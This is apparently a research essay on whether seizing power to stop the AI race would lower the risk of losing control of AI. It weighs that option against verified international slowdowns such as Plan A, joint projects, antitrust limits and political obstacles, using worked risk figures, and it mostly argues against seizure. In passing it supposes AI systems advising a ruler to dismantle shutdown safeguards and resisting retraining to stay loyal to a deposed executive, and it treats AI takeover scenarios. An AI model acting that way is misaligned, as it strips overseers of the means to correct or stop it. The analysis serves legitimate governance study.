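A careful ruler could try to keep some ways to stop the AI, for example by leaving power stations under manual control, keeping some military units free of AI, or giving a separate team the means to shut the system down. But anything that could stop the AI could also weaken a ruler who depends on it. Power station workers could strike, the military units could stage their own coup, and the separate team could threaten to shut the system down. An insecure ruler would be tempted to remove these safeguards one by one, and might do so on the AI's advice.

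Staff would also lose influence. In their 2017 email, Brockman and Sutskever disagreed with Musk's claim that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They thought the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on course for AGI. After a seizure, engineers who walked out in protest would matter even less, because the AI could do their work.

### When an attempt fails

A failed attempt could lower the risk if the authorities discovered it early. The AI Futures Project thinks a government that took the danger seriously could stop company insiders from making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment. It recommends that governments require transparency early on and later impose tamper-proof oversight on everyone at AI companies. A foiled plot might persuade a reluctant government to adopt these measures, and some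 of the same oversight would help expose misaligned AI.

Failure at a late stage would be much more dangerous. If the police arrested a chief executive whose AI already ran part of the army, the AI might try to free the executive or act on its own idea of what the executive would have wanted. It might also resist retraining, because a retrained system would no longer serve that person. People would then have lost control of the AI even though it had exactly the aims its trainer intended.

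The two sides might also reach a stalemate. Each would then have reason to give its AI more power and fewer restrictions before the other did, creating a race in which the leader would be only days ahead. Foreign governments might intervene as well, and a dispute that began over safety would become a war in which neither side could switch off its AI systems without risking defeat.

The damage could continue after order returned. If the plotters had claimed to be protecting the world from AI, others who wanted to slow its development might come under suspicion. Companies would trust one another less, and some might prepare to strike first next time. A defeated contender can also add to the competition. Musk, whose bid for control of OpenAI was lawful and did not involve force, founded a rival company, xAI, in 2023 after the bid failed.

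The effect of a failed attempt on the risk therefore depends on when it fails. Suppose an early failure lowers the later risk of losing control of AI from 30% to 20%, and a late failure raises it to 50%. If a third of failures are early, the average risk is 40%, the figure used in the earlier comparison between a seizure and continued competition. If two-thirds are early, the average is 30%, so failure leaves the risk unchanged on average. But competent plotters would try to stay hidden until they were ready to win, and the better they were at hiding, the more likely a failure would come late.

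## How seizure compares with agreed ways of slowing down

A seizure makes sense only if there is no better way to end the race. The comparison so far has assumed that competition would otherwise continue. But governments may regulate frontier developers, the leading countries may agree to slow down, or they may lawfully combine their projects. The baseline has to include the chance of each.

### A baseline with some chance of agreement

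Suppose the risk of losing control of AI is 12% under an agreement and 36% in an unchecked race. If agreement has a one-in-four chance, the baseline risk is

0.25 × 0.12 + 0.75 × 0.36 = 0.30,

the same as in the earlier illustration. If the chance of agreement rises to one in two, the baseline falls to 0.24. An attempted seizure with an 80% chance of success gave a risk of 0.244, so doubling the chance of agreement would do about as much good without anyone overthrowing a government.

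The table shows how the chance of agreement affects the case for a seizure. It keeps the earlier assumptions of a 10% risk that the AI takes control during the attempt, a 10% risk later under the controller, and a 40% risk later if the attempt fails.

| Chance of agreement | Baseline risk | Chance of success a seizure needs to lower the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.36 | 37% |
| 25% | 0.30 | 59% |
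| 50% | 0.24 | 81% |
| 75% | 0.18 | No chance is high enough |

Preparing for a seizure could also make agreement less likely. If rivals discovered the plan and the chance of agreement fell from 25% to 10%, the baseline would rise to 0.336 before any attempt. A plotter who cited this higher figure as a reason to act would be justifying the plot with harm it had caused.

Even someone who accepts the case for seizure has reason to try negotiation first. If talks have a one-in-four chance of producing an agreement, and a seizure with an 80% chance of success follows only if they fail, the total risk is 0.213, compared with 0.244 for an immediate seizure. This calculation leaves out the danger that builds up during the talks. It also assumes that the fallback plan stays secret, which Critch's point about intentions makes doubtful.

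### The deal in *AI 2040: Plan A*

The most detailed proposal for an agreement is Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The project's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Hamamoto (2026) summarises the steps in *What Is AI 2040?*. In 2029 the US proposes a deal and China accepts. The owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare their chips, and each country inspects the other's sites. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. In the meantime, developers stop all new training but continue to run existing models, and each country fits devices in the other's data centres to check that no one is training. Most other countries then join.

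Under the plan, research restarts in 2030, almost entirely in public. Developers gradually bring AI up to the level of top human experts, then pause there in 2035 to work on alignment. At first, they rely on secure data centres and on AI systems from different developers monitoring one another. By 2040, regulators trust the best systems enough to let development continue towards superintelligence. If alignment is still unsolved, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely, according to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

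The two governments don't have to trust each other for a deal to work. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can track new chips from the factory. Most existing chips are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and inspectors can trace many of the others through sales records. China has its own reason to accept, because it is behind in the race and the deal would bring it close to a tie.

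A controller who wanted to stop all other projects would have to find the same chips without their owners' help. Plan A would also leave many people free to look for mistakes. Each country would regulate its own companies, and outsiders could see how developers trained their models, which would make it harder to hide dangerous methods or secret loyalties. A controller could publish this information too, but could later withdraw it.

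*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, argues that what developers do during a slowdown matters more than how long it lasts. They need AI capable enough to help with safety research, and they need to study the kinds of system that will later become dangerous. They also need the freedom to choose safer but less efficient methods, such as models whose reasoning people can read. It puts the chance of a great future at 95% after ten years of Plan A done well, 50% after ten years of crude limits on computing power, and 20% with no slowdown. If those figures are even roughly right, a controller who only banned large training runs would gain much less than one who managed the research well.

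### If the deal collapses

Agreements can fail. The same author cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or significantly degrading within ten years. The author also sees about a 20% risk that a secret project overtakes the parties to the deal or comes close enough to force them to react. Astral Codex Ten points to nuclear arms control, where the Iran deal lasted barely two years and the last of the START treaties between the US and Russia expired in 2026. The risk of failure is one reason Plan A does not simply halt AI for fifty years.

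If the deal collapsed, the world could be worse off than if it had never made one. Plan A slows progress in algorithms but lets countries keep building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares the accumulated chips to fuel stacked up inside a city with a fire outside. Under the plan, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

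Plan A would put new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, within easy reach of the other country's military, so that if either country cheated, the other could destroy its chips. Forethought doubts that this would work, because a country that cheated might finish an intelligence explosion before anyone detected it, and the other country might decide not to strike. If the US cheated, China could destroy the American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own. It would also have to destroy the factories and robots that could rebuild the data centres, which by 2040 would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

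One fix Forethought suggests is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval. That would make the threat of bombing more credible, but it would also give AI a power that people might be unable to take back. Forethought leans towards a different kind of slowdown, which would start with a ban on new chip factories and data centres and let AI advance slowly through better algorithms. Algorithms are easier for secret projects to steal than data centres, but there would be much less computing power available for a race if the deal collapsed. Forethought remains sympathetic to Plan A overall.

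The 12% risk under an agreement has to include these failures. Suppose the risk is 5% if the agreement holds and 40% if it collapses. With a 20% chance of collapse, the average risk is 12%. If half of such agreements collapsed, the average would be 22.5%, and even a 50% chance of reaching an agreement would lower the baseline risk only to about 29%. A seizure with an 80% chance of success would then look better, at 24.4%.

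But a controller's ban can collapse too, since rulers die or lose power. If the ban had a 50% chance of ending too soon, and the risk after that was also 40%, the later risk under the controller would rise from 10% to 25%. The total risk from attempting a seizure would then be 35.2%, higher than the baseline under either kind of agreement.

### A joint project that answers to others

Governments could also pool frontier AI development in one project. This would end competition between them, as a seizure might, but they could still overrule the project's leaders.

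Joint ownership alone would not make a project accountable. If one government ran the computers and another only received reports, the second would depend on the first much as citizens depend on a ruler. Several governments would need to share control of the model weights, so that no leader could train or use a model alone. The project would also need inspectors its head could not dismiss, and courts and legislatures that could remove the head. Hastings-Woodhouse's safety board, with binding powers from Congress, is a national version of this idea.

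Any single AI project could apply one safety standard, but it would also make a coup easier. Kokotajlo opposes any monopoly on AI, and Plan A instead lets dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the leaders. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* adds that trusting one group with every safety decision would be risky.

A national takeover of AI companies may be politically easier than either. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement was surprised that Plan A leaves this out, because the US government has legal powers to take over companies and many voters dislike the AI industry. The reader doubts that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it to private companies. Even a lawful takeover could end badly if the president gained sole control of the AI.

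To see how a joint project affects the baseline, suppose that an agreement and an accountable joint project each have a one-in-four chance of happening, and that the race continues otherwise. Suppose also that the risk of losing control of AI is 12% under the agreement, 20% under the joint project and 36% if the race continues. The baseline risk is then 26%, and a seizure with an 80% chance of success would lower it by less than two percentage points.

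### Many actors instead of one

Critch proposes a looser alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He accepts that humanity may need to change course drastically but doesn't want any single person, institution or AI system to bring the change about. In a "pivotal process", many states and companies each carry out part of the change openly.

Critch's example is an "immune system" against rogue AI, in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices can disable any computers that appear to be running rogue systems. This would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if some companies designed the devices and several governments separately installed them. Critch thinks the process would be safer because the world would change piece by piece, and more practical because nobody would have to fear a laboratory that planned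 to change everything at once. He does not predict that people will manage the coordination.

Yudkowsky replied that the example sounded gentler only because it was vague. He asked who would run the network, how they would monitor every computer, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. Other readers pointed out that a system complex enough to recognise rogue AI would probably have flaws that the AI could exploit, and that a false alarm might lead to an attack on another country's computers.

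These are fair objections to the example, which Critch says needs more work. They also apply to a controller, who would need at least as much monitoring and force. Governments that had agreed to a network could refuse to let anyone use it on their territory, or withdraw if its operators abused it, but a controller would have no reason to let them do either.

Another reader, commenting on the post by Critch, objected to treating pivotal acts as unthinkable and argued that people should try to prepare for the possibility that one will be necessary. The reader said that adding safeguards and delays to a careful project makes it less likely to cause a disaster, but may increase the chance that a careless project causes one. The reader compared this to the American ban on some COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which prevented harm from bad tests but caused more harm through the lack of testing.

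This is a good reason to study drastic options, and the comment does not call for a seizure of power. It is a weaker reason to prefer one actor to many, unless many actors would be too slow. The reader expects an AI system to destroy the world within a few years of the first AGI unless something pivotal happens first. Someone who shares that view would see little time for a process that depends on dozens of governments.

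### Why one company cannot do it alone

By mid-2026 Anthropic, a leading AI developer, was openly asking for a way to slow down. Its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May. In a repeated test of how much Claude can speed up the training code for a small AI model, the average speed-up rose from about three times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic warns that AI may eventually build its own successors, and that small faults in alignment could grow from one generation to the next until people lost control.

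Anthropic says it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. But if Anthropic stopped alone, another company would take the lead and the others would have no more reason to stop than before. For a pause to be useful, well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check that the others were complying. They would also need to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too.

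The main difficulty with an agreed slowdown is verification. Anthropic notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continued could take the lead. Governments have built inspection systems for other weapons, but doing so took decades. Plan A is more optimistic. Rodriguez and Cox report its estimates that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that the first inspection equipment would cost less than $10 billion. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) also finds workable ways to check some agreements, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Harack thinks that research now could make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to national security.

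Scientific American reported that Anthropic's call came days after the company confidentially filed to go public, and that sceptics saw the call as a way to draw regulators' attention to the frontier while Anthropic kept racing. The company's offer is also easy to make as long as nobody can meet its conditions. Its later decision to delay a training run without waiting for anyone is somewhat better evidence that it is willing to slow down.

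### What AI workers asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". In it, they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 867 gave their names and 267 signed anonymously, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*.

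The statement's signatories included Dario Amodei and two other Anthropic co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, counted more than 1,200 signatures a day later. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow development.

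The signatories ask for the means to slow down if necessary, but do not yet ask anyone to do so. That request is easier to support than a call to slow down now, and it commits them to less. Still, the statement is evidence against the idea that everyone at the frontier would race whatever the others did. The signatories say that no company can slow down alone without losing too much, which is what people in Carlsmith's stag hunt would say if they preferred to cooperate but did not yet expect others to.

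Pressure for an agreement grew in September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believed no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI had just released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. In a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on frontier developers to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing AI development.

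### Whether companies may legally agree to pause

American developers that took up this call might break the law. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of many such agreements, but normally condemn some kinds outright, including agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. A joint pause in developing and releasing AI looks much like an agreement to limit production.

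Felstead considers a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses and tells the others, who pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. Letting each company decide for itself whether to pause carries little legal risk but gives little assurance that the others will stop. A binding agreement carries the most legal risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products. The commitments, notices and penalties that make a pause effective are also evidence of an unlawful agreement.

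Courts may not accept safety as a defence. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might treat catastrophic risks from AI differently, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from state governments even if federal officials approved of the pause.

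Congress could remove most of this problem by requiring developers to stop when their models reached specified levels of danger, because companies that stop to obey a law are not conspiring. Clearer guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission would also help, and by June 2026 they had opened an inquiry into cooperation between competitors. Felstead does not want a general exemption, which companies could use to cover ordinary collusion. Antitrust law is a poor argument for seizing control, because changing a statute is far easier than overthrowing the government.

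### Governments and investors

Politics may be a greater obstacle. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a gridlocked Congress, an administration that had only recently accepted the idea of AI safety, and tensions with China. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that verification does not determine which country keeps the lead. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, which the US may find unacceptable. If the US kept a decisive advantage instead, China would see the deal as a way of holding it back.

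The two governments would also disagree about what the rules meant. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* discusses a case from the scenario in which a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to learn on the job. The discovery could be very profitable and very dangerous, and governments would have to decide whether to allow it. According to the critique, Plan A has no procedure for settling such a dispute short of destroying data centres.

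Companies and their investors have a lot to lose. Anthropic's last funding round before its June essay valued it at close to $1 trillion, a price investors paid because they expected growth. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* predicts that companies will resist publishing their research because rivals could copy it. Forethought notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger opposition to destroying data centres.

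Plan A is unlikely to be adopted by governments, in its authors' view. Rodriguez and Cox give the authors' estimate of the chance as 5–20%, and Hamamoto gives a range of 3–15% across five of them. Hamamoto also reports their odds for other paths, and Eli Lifland's estimates of how each would turn out if the US attempted it from early 2029.

| Path | Authors' odds that it happens | Chance of a misaligned AI takeover | Chance of a great future |
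|---|---|---|---|
| Verified deal with China (Plan A) | 3–15% | 28% | 42% |
| Sabotage of China to gain time | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| Domestic regulation that buys time | 8–25% | 55% | 25% |
| A leading company uses its own lead for safety | 10–20% | 60% | 20% |
| Race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 75% | 10% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than the other paths in the table. The race is the likeliest path, but none of the authors gives it more than even odds. Weighting each path by the middle of its range, and leaving out the few the table does not cover, gives a takeover risk of about 61%, compared with 75% in a race. On these figures, someone who compared a seizure with the race alone would overstate its benefit by about 14 percentage points.

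### If agreement is impossible

The case for a seizure is stronger if no agreement can work. In the earlier illustration, the baseline risk would be 36% instead of 30%. A seizure with an even chance of success, which previously raised the risk, would now lower it slightly, to 32.5%. If a failed attempt also became more dangerous, with a later risk of 46% instead of 40%, the seizure would need about a 48% chance of success, still below the 59% it needed when agreement had a one-in-four chance.

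Some things that could make agreement impossible would also make a seizure less useful. If inspectors could not find secret data centres, whoever seized control might not find them either. If China refused to accept any limit on its AI, a new ruler in Washington would still have China to race against.

A seizure would help most if other governments were willing to slow down and only domestic politics prevented it. The new ruler could then sign the treaty that Congress had rejected. Since Plan A does not rely on trust, China might accept it even from a usurper. But the ruler would have to let China inspect the data centres that kept the regime in power, and give China the ability to destroy them. Few people who had just risked their lives to gain control would agree to that. Domestic opposition is also the obstacle that an election or an alarming accident is most likely to remove.

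People who want to seize control are badly placed to judge whether agreement is impossible, because they would gain power if it were. Opinion can also change quickly. Felstead recalls that in 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling on developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Three years later, employees and leaders of the same companies were asking for help to slow down.

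### A lower risk and a worse future

A seizure could lower the risk of losing control of AI and still make the future worse. Suppose a future is worth 1 if people keep control of AI and nobody has seized power, 0 if people lose control of AI, and *v* if someone has seized power and keeps AI under control.

With a baseline risk of 0.30, not attempting a seizure is worth 0.70. An attempt with an 80% chance of success has a 64.8% chance of producing a lasting controller who keeps control of AI. It has a 10.8% chance of failing without a later loss of control. The attempt is therefore worth

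0.648 × *v* + 0.108,

which is more than 0.70 only if *v* is above about 0.91. Life under the controller would have to be at least 91% as good as life in a world where nobody had seized power, even though the seizure cut the risk of losing control from 30% to 24.4%. If one in five of the futures without this seizure ended in someone else's equally bad dictatorship, the threshold would fall only to about 89%.

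In the plan to sabotage China, the US merges its main AI companies into one project under the president. Lifland estimates a 50% risk of AI takeover under this plan and 55% under domestic regulation, but gives both a 25% chance of a great future.

Agreements can involve this trade-off too. Forethought worries that Plan A would shrink America's advantage over China in computing power from about ten to one to less than two to one. If the deal then collapsed and China won the race, a single dictator could end up ruling the world. Forethought still thinks the plan reduces the risk of AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of such a dictatorship.

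Tom Davidson goes further and argues that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. Today's AI models are in many ways more patient and honest than most people, and developers can choose which behaviour to reward, whereas people have often gained from being selfish or cruel. Davidson acknowledges that an AI takeover would suggest this training had failed. But a person who seizes control of the world is also unlikely to be typical, and may be vengeful or sadistic.

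One reply is that even a bad ruler shares human pleasures and attachments and would probably want other people to exist, whereas a misaligned AI might kill everyone and fill the future with things nobody values. The good behavior of current models may also be weak evidence about the aims of a system capable of taking over. A ruler might improve with time and security, as Herd expects, but an AI that already had the wrong aims would have no reason to change them.

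These replies make it plausible that an AI takeover would usually be worse than a human one, especially if it killed everyone. They don't show that a human takeover would be nearly as good as no takeover, which the 91% threshold requires. If Davidson is right that the two kinds of takeover could be about equally bad, the seizure in this example raises the chance of one or the other from 30% to about 89%.
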